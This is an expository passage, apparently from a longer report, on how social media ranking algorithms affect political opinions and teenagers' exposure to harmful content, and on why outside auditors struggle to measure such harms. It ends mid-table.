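The table above also fits the explanation. After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. If the ranking shifts opinions early and the shift lasts, long-standing users' opinions would have changed before the experiment began.

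However, the experiment didn't randomize whom people followed, so it can't show that the followed accounts kept the opinions in place. People may keep an opinion once they have formed it. Also, the people who started on newest first had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older and more educated than the other group. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits like a desire for control. A more direct test would take people off the ranked feed and also remove the accounts it had led them to follow.

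The problem also affects other comparisons with chronological timelines. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological timelines in their study contained accounts that users may have found through the ranking. Twitter's old control group is less vulnerable because its members had never had a ranked timeline, though their friends had.

### Moving one kind of post

Switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed users less uncivil content but more political content and more untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. A more focused experiment keeps the ranked feed as the baseline and changes the position of only one kind of post.

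Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of altering people's X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. *Science* published their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it inserted more such posts. All 1,256 participants saw their normal feed for the first three days. For the next seven, some saw an altered feed, while a control group in each experiment kept the normal one.

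On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Both intervals came close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the warming), but the effects were in opposite directions, as one would expect if they were real. Participants who saw fewer of the posts also felt less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey afterwards didn't show this reduction.

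The experiment shows that this content affects feelings towards the other party, but not that X's ranking amplifies it. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, testing five alternative rankings with 9,386 users over six months around the same election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The full polarisation index, one of ten main outcomes, fell by only 0.027 SD. That drop was only just significant, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it is in the same direction as Piccardi's result. Support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

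These experiments alter the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else, including the politicians and journalists who write many of the posts, carries on as before. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, writers would probably adapt. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger then, but their design can't test this. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining experiments with models of the whole system, but such models rely on the same kinds of assumptions about users that weaken research on feedback loops.

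### Different platforms, owners and periods

The experiments at Meta and X conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, switching the ranking off did not detectably change political attitudes. Switching it on did change them at X, but the Meta experiment did not test this. The X experiment also measured opinions on events in the news, which are probably easier to shift than feelings about a party.

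The platforms may still differ. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promotes whatever engages people, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative content. If so, the same software could favour the left in another country. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, notes that the researchers who studied X said owners' preferences may matter. Elon Musk had bought the platform more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Trump about a year after it. But Twitter's ranking already increased the reach of right-wing parties more than that of left-wing parties in 2020, under different owners, so Musk's preferences can't be the whole explanation.

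X has since replaced the 2023 ranker, most recently with the Grok-based model it published in January 2026. The experiment is still good evidence that a ranked feed can shift opinions, but its figures come from a system that no longer runs. Tucker and Allen argue in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that any platform's later changes may invalidate earlier findings. Extensions like Piccardi's at least let researchers repeat a test without asking the company.

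### When a change counts as harm

Someone who moved towards Republican priorities on X may have been misled, or may have met reasonable arguments that their old feed lacked, and their survey answers would look the same either way. A shift to the right or left is not in itself a harm. People who object to the ranking whichever way it pushes are usually concerned about something else, such as a company influencing voters without telling them, or activists taking the place of news reporting.

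Changes that sound like improvements also have drawbacks. Removing reshares on Facebook cut untrustworthy content by almost a third, but it also cut political news by more than half, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. In Stray's experiment, adding posts from credible news sources reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD but worsened an index of users' experiences on the platforms by 0.068 SD. Whether that ranking is better depends on how much users value lower polarisation relative to a slightly worse experience.

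## When a sequence of recommendations is harmful though no single item is

In Piccardi's experiment on X, a language model judged each post on its own. Some complaints about ranking can't be tested that way, because they concern the sequence of items a person sees. Watching one video about losing weight probably doesn't harm a teenager, but watching fifty in an evening may, even if each one follows the platform's rules.

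### What makes a feed a rabbit hole

A rabbit hole is a run of increasingly similar or extreme recommendations that follows from a user's earlier behaviour. Suppose one video in ten in a boy's feed is about fitness on Monday. Because he watches those to the end, the share rises to seven in ten by Friday, and the subject moves from push-ups to steroids. The definition doesn't require harm, so a feed that fills with sourdough videos after someone watches one is also a rabbit hole.

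A filter bubble is a narrow range of content, however it came about. A cyclist who follows only cycling accounts is in one from the first day, without being led there gradually. Addictive design means features such as endless scroll and autoplay, which can keep someone watching even a varied feed for three hours. The European Commission has treated addictive design separately from rabbit holes in its preliminary findings against TikTok, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* A single video that breaks the rules can appear in any feed.

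These problems often occur together, since a person who scrolls for longer gives the model more reactions to learn from. But they need different remedies. For example, switching off autoplay does not change which video comes next when the user swipes.

### Why moderators miss it

Suppose 1,000 people see a video in which someone describes a bad week. For 990 of them, it appears between a sports clip and a recipe, but for the other ten, it is the fortieth such video that day. A moderator who looks only at the video has to make one decision for all 1,000 people. Deleting it deprives the 990 of a video that some of them may find comforting, and the ten will still get a similar one from someone else.

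In its 2025 risk assessment, which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires, TikTok accepts that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when the videos comply with its rules. The company's main remedy is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem in quantity. Isola points out that the assessment doesn't specify how much repetition these models allow.

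A rule against more than two sad videos in a row would still allow two sad ones, one about football, two more sad ones and so on, so two-thirds of the feed could be sad. A limit of one in ten would still allow 50 sad videos a day for someone who watches 500.

TikTok rates the risk that remains after its precautions as "Medium", and supports this partly with counts of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that are not removed, so these counts could be the same whether it worked perfectly or not at all. As Isola notes, they can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

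Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 73% of them had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rule, and almost 10% broke the rules. The figures come from a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026.

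That is about 540 videos a day, of which about 390 were sad but permitted and about 50 were forbidden. Perfect moderation would have removed the forbidden videos, and the sad ones would then have made up about 81% of the feed.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that ranking creates harmful rabbit holes rests on four claims:

1. The system treats watching as a sign of interest.
2. It responds with more of the same, or with stronger versions of it.
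3. Vulnerable people watch material that is bad for them.
4. Seeing a lot of it makes their condition worse.

If all four are true, a model with no label for distress will recommend distressing videos mainly to the people they hurt most, even if nobody at the company intends this or knows about it.

Hardly anyone disputes that YouTube and TikTok use watching as a signal to rank videos. The signal's known weakness strengthens the argument, because someone who can't look away from an upsetting video may leave the same record as someone who enjoys it, unless one of them presses a feedback button.

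People have disagreed for years about whether platforms respond with more of the same or with something more extreme. The longest dispute was about politics on YouTube.

### YouTube and the far right

By the late 2010s, journalists and campaigners were describing a "radicalization pipeline" that led YouTube's viewers from mild political commentary to the far right. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) looked for this pipeline in 330,925 videos from 349 channels. It sorted the channels into mainstream media and three other groups: the contrarian "Intellectual Dark Web", the "alt-lite", and the openly white-nationalist "alt-right".

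They then traced users through more than 72 million comments and found that people moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. A large share of those commenting on alt-right videos had earlier commented on the milder channels. They also collected over two million recommendations in 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but alt-right ones could be reached only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

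The comments are good evidence that some people moved, but not of why. A commenter might have followed a link from another site or a friend's advice. The recommendations were collected using accounts with no viewing history, so they weren't the ones these commenters had seen.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used browsing records from more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. This viewing seemed to match people's tastes across the rest of the web.

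*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined browsing records with surveys of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely got recommendations for these channels while watching videos from other kinds of channels.

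YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend less borderline material, so the 2020 figures can't show what happened earlier. The 2016–2019 browsing records do cover the earlier period, so it is harder to attribute the whole disagreement to YouTube's change.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated test accounts to follow trails of YouTube recommendations. The share of recommendations from channels classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, rose as the accounts moved along the trail, especially for accounts trained on very right-wing videos. That share never passed 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts got at least one recommendation from such a channel.

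### Bots that only follow recommendations

A browsing record mixes what the person wanted with what the system suggested. Ribeiro and Hosseinmardi, whose earlier papers had suggested different conclusions, worked with others on an experiment to separate the two. The experiment, reported in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023, final version 2024), began with the viewing histories of real users.

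In the learning phase, several bots all watch the same sequence of videos from one user's history. YouTube then has the same evidence about each bot. In the next phase, one bot goes on watching whatever the real user watched next, while the others ignore the user and pick from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The comparison is:

effect of following recommendations = partisanship of what the rule-following bots watch − partisanship of what the user watched

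Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of the user's next 50 videos are highly partisan, compared with 12 of the bots' next 50. The effect is the bots' share minus the user's, or 24% − 40% = −16 percentage points. It would be positive if YouTube were pushing this person towards the extreme faster than they wanted to go.

On average, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan material than real users did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. After a burst of highly partisan videos, real users also went on to watch more such content than bots that had seen the same burst and then followed the recommendations. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, though the homepage changed more slowly.

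This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube after 2019 pushed a typical passive viewer towards the political extremes. But the baseline is what users chose while YouTube was showing them suggestions. Twelve partisan videos in 50 could also be many more than a newcomer would get. Bots also can't develop new preferences from what they watch. If ten partisan recommendations make a person want an eleventh, then under this design, the eleventh counts as the user's own demand.

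*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's opinions, which studies using bots can't measure. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a site built to look like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations that the researchers had made either balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations had little detectable effect on opinions about policy. However, the exposure was short, and a rabbit hole may take weeks to develop.

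In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms, Narayanan argues that patterns such as YouTube "rabbit holes" come from the interaction between the algorithm and users' behavior, not from either alone. Bots can separate the algorithm's effect from the user's over the next few dozen videos, but over months each influences the other.

The political findings also don't transfer easily to distressed teenagers. An operator accused of pushing people to the far right has a fairly good defense if its feed merely follows what they watch. That defense doesn't work against the four-part argument above, because the complaint there is that the system followed what the person watched.

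### Test accounts posing as teenagers

Most evidence on teenagers' feeds comes from accounts set up by researchers. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* (2022), accounts posing as 13-year-olds got harmful content every 39 seconds. The DCU Anti-Bullying Centre (2024) used ten blank smartphones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. On each service, two accounts posed as boys who looked for ordinary content such as gym videos and sport, two sought out anti-feminist influencers, and the fifth sought out nothing, so the researchers could see what the service recommended to an account that had shown no interests.

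The campaign group behind the 2022 study, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), published *The Looks Trap* in 2026. It covers "looksmaxxing", a trend in which young men try to change their appearance drastically, sometimes with severe diets or unregulated drugs. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Researchers set up six TikTok accounts in Ireland, Britain and the United States, each registered as a 13-year-old boy's. To imitate anxiety about the body, they paused on and liked videos about muscle building, fitness and appearance, and they recorded 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling.

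One account got harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another got suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, seven in ten recommended posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, and CCDH judged that one in four broke TikTok's rules. Five of the six accounts got at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and three entered what the researchers called a rabbit hole of such posts.

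Ordinary moderation should have caught many of these posts. The rest are more relevant to this section. Even if every rule-breaking post was about body image, at least 45% of the second hour's posts were on that theme and broke no rule.

The most quoted finding is a 19-fold rise in suicide and self-harm recommendations. According to Faisal, this compares the second hour with the first. Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the page that campaigns on the findings, describes it as the change after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". Either way, the figure compares the same accounts earlier and later, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the simulated anxiety. An account that scrolled for two hours without pausing on anything would have shown this, as the blank accounts in the Dublin study were meant to do.

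A ratio also doesn't show the starting level. Across all six accounts, a rise from 2 posts to 38 and a rise from 20 to 380 are both 19-fold. If about half of the 6,781 posts came in the second hour, 38 posts would be about 1% of that hour's total and 380 would be about 11%.

TikTok spokesperson Mahsau Cullinane objected that real teenagers don't usually use the app this way, and pointed to the safety features in teenagers' accounts and to keyword filters for parents. The company added that six simulated accounts can't represent every teenager.

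The company is right that the study can't show how common such feeds are. Three accounts out of six is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 88%, and that range applies only to accounts that behave like these. The accounts also viewed a post about every six seconds, so each saw about as many posts in two hours as Chase Nasca saw in two days.

But one account is enough to disprove a claim that safeguards reliably block harmful content. If an account registered to a 13-year-old gets self-harm content within five minutes, TikTok's protections failed in that case, whether or not the account behaved like a typical user. The accounts also support the claim that the system recommends more of what a user watches and likes, at least on TikTok and for this subject, though the size of this effect is hard to measure without a control.

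### Whether the repetition does the damage

Test accounts can't show whether vulnerable people watch what hurts them, because researchers choose what to watch on them. Real users' viewing histories are better for that. Researchers writing in the Daily Maverick (2026) collected the TikTok viewing histories of 142 young men in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom, partly because platforms had dismissed dummy accounts as unrealistic. For its study of looksmaxxing, the Centre for Young Lives used test accounts posing as a 14-year-old boy and held discussions with 33 boys and young men, according to Kids and Youth.

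Josh Sargent, a 16-year-old British writer quoted in Movember's *Inside the manosphere*, says he was drawn in between about 12 and 14. He recalls that suggestions could go within a few swipes from fairly harmless fitness videos to rigid ideas about what a man must be. Accounts like his make it plausible that vulnerable people keep watching, but they come from people who noticed what was happening and chose to speak about it.

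The weakest premise is that repeated exposure makes people worse. Movember, a men's health organisation, found that young men who regularly engage with masculinity influencers report more psychological distress, and 27% say the content can leave them feeling worthless. The influencers may cause the distress, or distressed young men may seek them out. Both could also be true, as we would expect if the rabbit-hole argument were right, but a single survey isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

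Chase Nasca's feed has the same limitation. It contained thousands of sad videos, but we can't tell from it how he would have felt without them. We also can't tell from the count which ones he lingered on and which he swiped past.

Researchers can't ethically assign depressed teenagers to two weeks of videos about despair, but they can remove such videos from some people's feeds and compare those people with others who still get them. TikTok was able to make this comparison because, when it changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop floods of harmful content, it kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. Nasca was in this group. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the internal review found the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

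In any group of 15 million people, some will die by suicide within a year whatever their feeds contain, so his being in the group can't show that the old version caused his death. Comparing the two groups might have shown whether the old version raised the risk of distress. According to Stanciuc, TikTok used the groups to find out whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", its measure of how well the app keeps its users.

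New York's attorney general has since added the test to a lawsuit against the company. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that TikTok confirmed in court that some users keep "the original experience" during its tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. Records of who was in which group and measures of those users' mental health would together be much better evidence on that question than more test accounts.

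## Why harms from learned ranking are hard to audit

An audit is a systematic test of whether a system has a stated harmful property. Either the operator or an outsider can carry one out, but outsiders usually have much less access to the system and its records. TikTok could compare users on its old and new algorithms because it had assigned users to each one and kept the records.

The argument that learned ranking is hard to audit combines six claims. No line of code that a person could read specifies the harmful behaviour. What the system shows depends on each user's history, so nobody can test every input. The model and the content keep changing. The harm may come from a pattern across many recommendations, none of which is wrong by itself. People disagree about what counts as harmful. The company under audit controls access to the evidence. Each claim is at least partly true, but several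 apply equally to a feed that shows the newest posts first.

### No line to point to

Suppose parents suspect that a feed shows dieting videos to unhappy teenagers. If an engineer had written a rule to do this, an auditor could find it in the code, and the rule would be evidence that somebody chose the result. But if a model learned to do it, the auditor could read all the code and find only instructions to predict watch time.

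In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a German media institute, says that earlier versions of X's code directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts, while such preferences are now built into the trained model. Wiedemann thinks the model favours right-wing extremist content because anger attracts reactions. That may be right, but nobody could check it by reading X's January release, which lacked the trained model.

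Learned models are harder to predict than hand-written rules because nobody can follow a calculation with trillions of numbers. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general reason, calling it mathematically impossible to determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code rather than running it. That impossibility also covers hand-written programs, since no method can predict the behaviour of every possible program. Many individual programs are still easy to predict, such as a filter for posts over 48 hours old.

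Nobody can follow a large enough set of hand-written rules either. Forty yes-or-no rules can combine in more than a trillion ways, and Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact neural networks. Changing even one hand-set number can have surprising effects. In a simulation in Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms, making users 10% less likely to see a post in their feeds hardly changed how far it spread, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach to a tenth.

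Lipton distinguishes understanding a whole system at once from being able to explain each of its parts. A large set of rules is too big to understand at once, but its parts can still have explanations. If a post is missing, an engineer can trace which of forty filters removed it, and the person who wrote that filter can defend or change it. The numbers in an embedding have no author who could do this. Rules therefore lose much, but not all, of their advantage over learned ranking as they multiply.

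### Too many histories to try

A user who can watch or skip each of 50 videos has about a quadrillion possible histories, before counting likes or which videos appeared. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that testing them all is infeasible.

Repeating the same behaviour doesn't produce the same feed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two automated accounts that behaved identically. The hashtags on the videos in their feeds had an average Jaccard similarity of only 10%. An auditor can therefore conclude little from a difference between two accounts' feeds without knowing how much feeds differ when accounts behave identically.

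An auditor can test a random sample of histories instead of every one, just as a pollster interviews a sample of voters. A random sample of 1,000 people gives about as precise an estimate for a country as for a city. The sample size needed depends much more on how rare the harm is and how it is spread among users than on the total number of histories.

### How much an auditor has to look at

Suppose one showing in 10,000 is harmful. The chance of seeing at least one harmful item in n independent showings is:

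chance = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each showing of a post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, an auditor who views 10,000 showings has only a 63% chance of seeing a harmful one. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 showings, or 50 hours of scrolling at one post every six seconds. On a platform with 10 billion showings a day, the same rate would mean a million harmful showings daily.

Measuring a change in the rate of harmful recommendations takes far more data than finding one example. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ranking doubles the rate, from 1 in 10,000 under some baseline to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 235,000 showings from each feed, and someone has to judge them all.

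Broad categories of forbidden content account for more than 1 in 10,000 views. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08%. An auditor would need about 1,500 independent showings for a 95% chance of seeing an example of the first, and about 4,000 for the second. According to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* (2021), 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is more realistic for something narrower, such as videos that promote one dangerous diet.

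But the showings in one person's feed aren't independent. If harmful videos come in runs of ten, an average of 1 in 10,000 means one run per 100,000 showings, so the auditor needs about 300,000 showings instead of 30,000.

If a harm affects only 1% of users, the chance that 20 randomly chosen accounts include no affected users is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Scrolling for longer on the same accounts doesn't change that chance. The auditor needs about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user.

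Both problems can occur together. If all the harm in the first example falls on 1% of users, one in every 100 items those users see is harmful. An auditor who can look at 30,000 showings then does much better by spreading them over more people:

| Randomly chosen accounts | Showings per account | Chance of seeing any harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,500 | 18% |
| 300 | 100 | 85% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 95% |

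An auditor who knows which users are at risk can imitate them and needs far fewer accounts than one who doesn't. Campaigners who posed as anxious 13-year-old boys on TikTok found self-harm videos with six accounts. But this method works only if the auditor has guessed correctly whom to imitate.

For an internal Meta study, researchers asked teenagers how Instagram made them feel, then sampled what they had seen over three months. The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* reports that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers in the study. If one teenager in five were in the first group, the overall average would be 4.7%, which would not reveal the difference. It is unclear from these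 figures whether Instagram pushed this material to the unhappier teenagers or they sought it out.

Averages can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model playing one of 14 characters. They changed the age, gender or location that X could see but kept the character's instructions the same. Across all characters, these changes mostly had no detectable effect. Within individual characters, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce. X's response to the changes probably did vary by character, but about half of the significant effects may be false positives, and it is hard to tell which ones with only about 20 accounts per character in each condition.

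### A moving target

In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok, including one more than three years old. The work took about nine person-months. The earlier audits had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but the new one found that watching videos did. Using a different measure could also change the findings completely.

Without the videos from the earlier audits, nobody can tell a change in TikTok's algorithm from a change in what people were posting. The recommender may also never have used most of the likes and follows that the researchers made through the website. These were missing from the account data they requested from TikTok.

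A change to a hand-written rule leaves a readable record, such as a reply weight that was 10 yesterday and is 2 today. Retraining can change numbers throughout a learned model, and an auditor can't predict the effect on the feed by comparing the old numbers with the new ones. An operator can partly address this by saving each version of the model and running the old and new versions on the same cases. The feed will still change under any ranking as new videos and news events appear.

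### Harms that no single showing contains

A woman who is never shown a job ad doesn't know she missed it, so she can't complain. The skew in who saw Facebook's job ads was visible only in totals across many users, so someone scrolling through one feed would have missed it. Similarly, a moderator who judges one video at a time misses a rabbit hole, because it is a pattern across many videos.

Auditors can measure these patterns if they collect enough showings or follow an account for long enough. Harms to society as a whole are harder to measure. Narayanan argues that A/B tests can't measure damage to democracy even in theory, because the damage affects people in both the test and control groups. Researchers could compare countries, or the years before and after a platform arrived, but they would differ in many other ways. Hand-written rules present the same problem. For example, a newest-first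 feed that rewarded constant posting could damage journalism for users in both groups.

### Deciding what counts as harm

The Japan Times reports that Instagram's rules didn't ban the material in Meta's study of teenagers, although parents, teenagers and outside experts had told the company it might be harmful. An auditor who used those rules as the standard would have counted none of it as a violation.

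Changing the rules or the reviewers' training can also change the measured rate. Google estimates how often people watch forbidden videos on YouTube by having reviewers check a sample of views, and its *Transparency Report* warns that the rate will rise if the rules expand. A stricter policy on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. On Instagram, the measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work.

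*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) assumes the standard is settled before the audit begins and treats the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and decides in advance how much evidence would overturn it.

Whether the law presumes that a feed is safe determines who has to prove what. If it does, the feed is still presumed safe after a check of 20 accounts finds no harmful content, even though such a check would find none 82% of the time if 1% of users were harmed. If the company instead has to prove that fewer than 1% of users are affected, it needs to check about 300 randomly chosen accounts and find no harm in any of them.

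People who reject an audit's definition of harm can reject its conclusion too, but they can still agree on what the audit measured if the auditor states the definition.

### What is easier with a model than with an editor

If a newspaper's front page features mostly men, the editor may sincerely give the wrong reason for that. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that people often don't know why they made a choice, and that algorithms could therefore make discrimination easier to prove. An auditor can rerun a model with one fact about a person changed and see whether the result changes, which is impossible with an editor.

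An auditor who also has the training program and the data can examine the choice of label, or retrain the model without a suspect input. The auditor can then work out how much of a gap between men and women comes from each choice. This is a strong argument against the claim that learning makes harms undetectable, but the method has limits when auditors apply it to feeds.

An audit that changes a single input can miss a proxy. In the earlier example of a job ad, switching a user's group would have changed nothing, and an auditor might have wrongly concluded that the ad reached both groups equally.

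Kleinberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions such as hiring, where the model scores a completed application. In a feed, changing the user's age in the model's input changes the next few videos, which may change what the user watches and therefore what the model recommends later. Rerunning the model with a different age shows the effect on the next screen, but the effect over a month also depends on how the user would react.

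These tests also require access to the model. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store the training data and every other component, and to allow them to be examined. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Outsiders typically have only black-box access, so they can see what a system shows in response to inputs, but not its code, model or data. Cen and Alur consider this the minimum for a meaningful audit, if auditors can choose the inputs. They add that auditors can't learn what the developers intended from this access alone.

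On a live feed, outsiders often can't repeat a request with one input changed. Morosini and colleagues could only observe what happened to the accounts they ran. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) partly overcomes this limit by cloning TikTok test accounts, so several copies start from the same history and the researchers can try a different feed control on each.

### Understanding the system and knowing its effects

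Narayanan holds that social media algorithms are simple to understand, and that companies' secrecy about some of the details is a separate problem. People understand how cars work, for example, even though many details of their design are proprietary. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that companies benefit from the "fundamentally inaccurate" portrayal of their feeds as vast systems they can barely control, because it lets them avoid responsibility for harm.

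Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that even developers can't always predict the exact outputs of these systems. Several of them worked on Instagram's policies, so they had an interest in how people saw its ranking. Their claim is compatible with Narayanan's, because an engineer can understand how a model predicts watch time without knowing which video it will put first for a particular teenager tomorrow.

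An auditor also needs data on outcomes. Knowing how an engine works isn't enough to determine how often passengers die in a particular car model, so independent agencies crash cars and count deaths on the road. According to the essay that compares feeds with cars, nobody outside the major social media companies can collect meaningful data of this kind about feeds.

In the same essay, Narayanan writes that researchers are not close to fully observing and explaining the feedback loops between people and algorithms, partly because their methods are immature and partly because they lack access.

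### Three kinds of obstacle

We can sort these obstacles by asking whether each would remain if the platform switched to a simple hand-written ranking, such as newest first, and whether it would remain if the company gave auditors everything it had.

| Source of the obstacle | With a simple hand-written ranking | With full disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Mostly goes away | Remains | No readable reason for a prediction; proxies nobody listed; retraining without a readable record of what changed |
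| Personalisation and scale | Remains | Remains | Rare harms; harms to a small group; harms that build up over a sequence; changing content |
| Secrecy | Remains | Goes away | Unpublished models and training data; no way to rerun the ranking; no records of who saw what |

A newest-first feed still differs between users, because people follow different accounts. If 1% of users follow mostly dieting accounts, a random sample of 20 people will probably include none of them under this ranking too. People would also disagree about what is harmful with either kind of ranking, as they do about newspapers.

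Some obstacles to auditing have more than one cause. An auditor needs the same 30,000 independent showings with or without the company's help, but the company can draw them from its records, while an outsider has to recruit users or run accounts. Disclosing these records would therefore make a large sample much easier to collect, though people or software would still have to judge the items. It would also reduce users' privacy, because the records include their viewing histories.

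All three kinds of difficulty affected the audits of Facebook's job ads. The researchers had to use voter lists and invisible pictures because they couldn't see who received each ad or run the delivery model. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but they would still have needed thousands of showings to measure the skew. With the model, they could have compared its predictions for men and women directly, but they would not have found a written rule about lumber jobs.

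## Auditing from the outside: test accounts, scraping and donated data

Researchers tested Facebook's job ads with a kind of audit study. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which later sued Facebook, developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Researchers have since sent employers equivalent CVs under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compared the replies.

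In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. They point out that the housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, while an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company. That company may notice the test and block it.

### Sorting audits by method and by problem

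Sandvig and colleagues describe five audit designs. In a code audit, researchers read the platform's code. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask users what they have seen. In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform many requests and saves the responses. In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users. In a crowdsourced audit, real people act as the testers.

The code audit has a precedent in air travel. Travel agents noticed that SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, often listed American's flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 US regulators required operators of booking systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to order flights and how much weight each had. A list of criteria and weights could fully explain a hand-written ranking, but not the learned part of a modern feed.

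Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a systematic review of algorithm audits, sorts them by the problem they look for:

- Discrimination means treating or affecting social groups differently, as with the job ads.
- Distortion means giving people a skewed picture of the world, for example by favouring one party's posts.
- Exploitation means misusing people's work or sensitive information.
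- Misjudgement means making wrong predictions or classifications.

Bandy found that audits had most often examined search engines, followed by advertising and recommendation.

### What each outside method can answer

Data donation, in which real users give researchers a record of what they were shown, falls somewhere between the user audit and the crowdsourced audit. Some volunteers export their history from the platform, while others install a browser extension that records the feed as they scroll.

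| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What the auditor records | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
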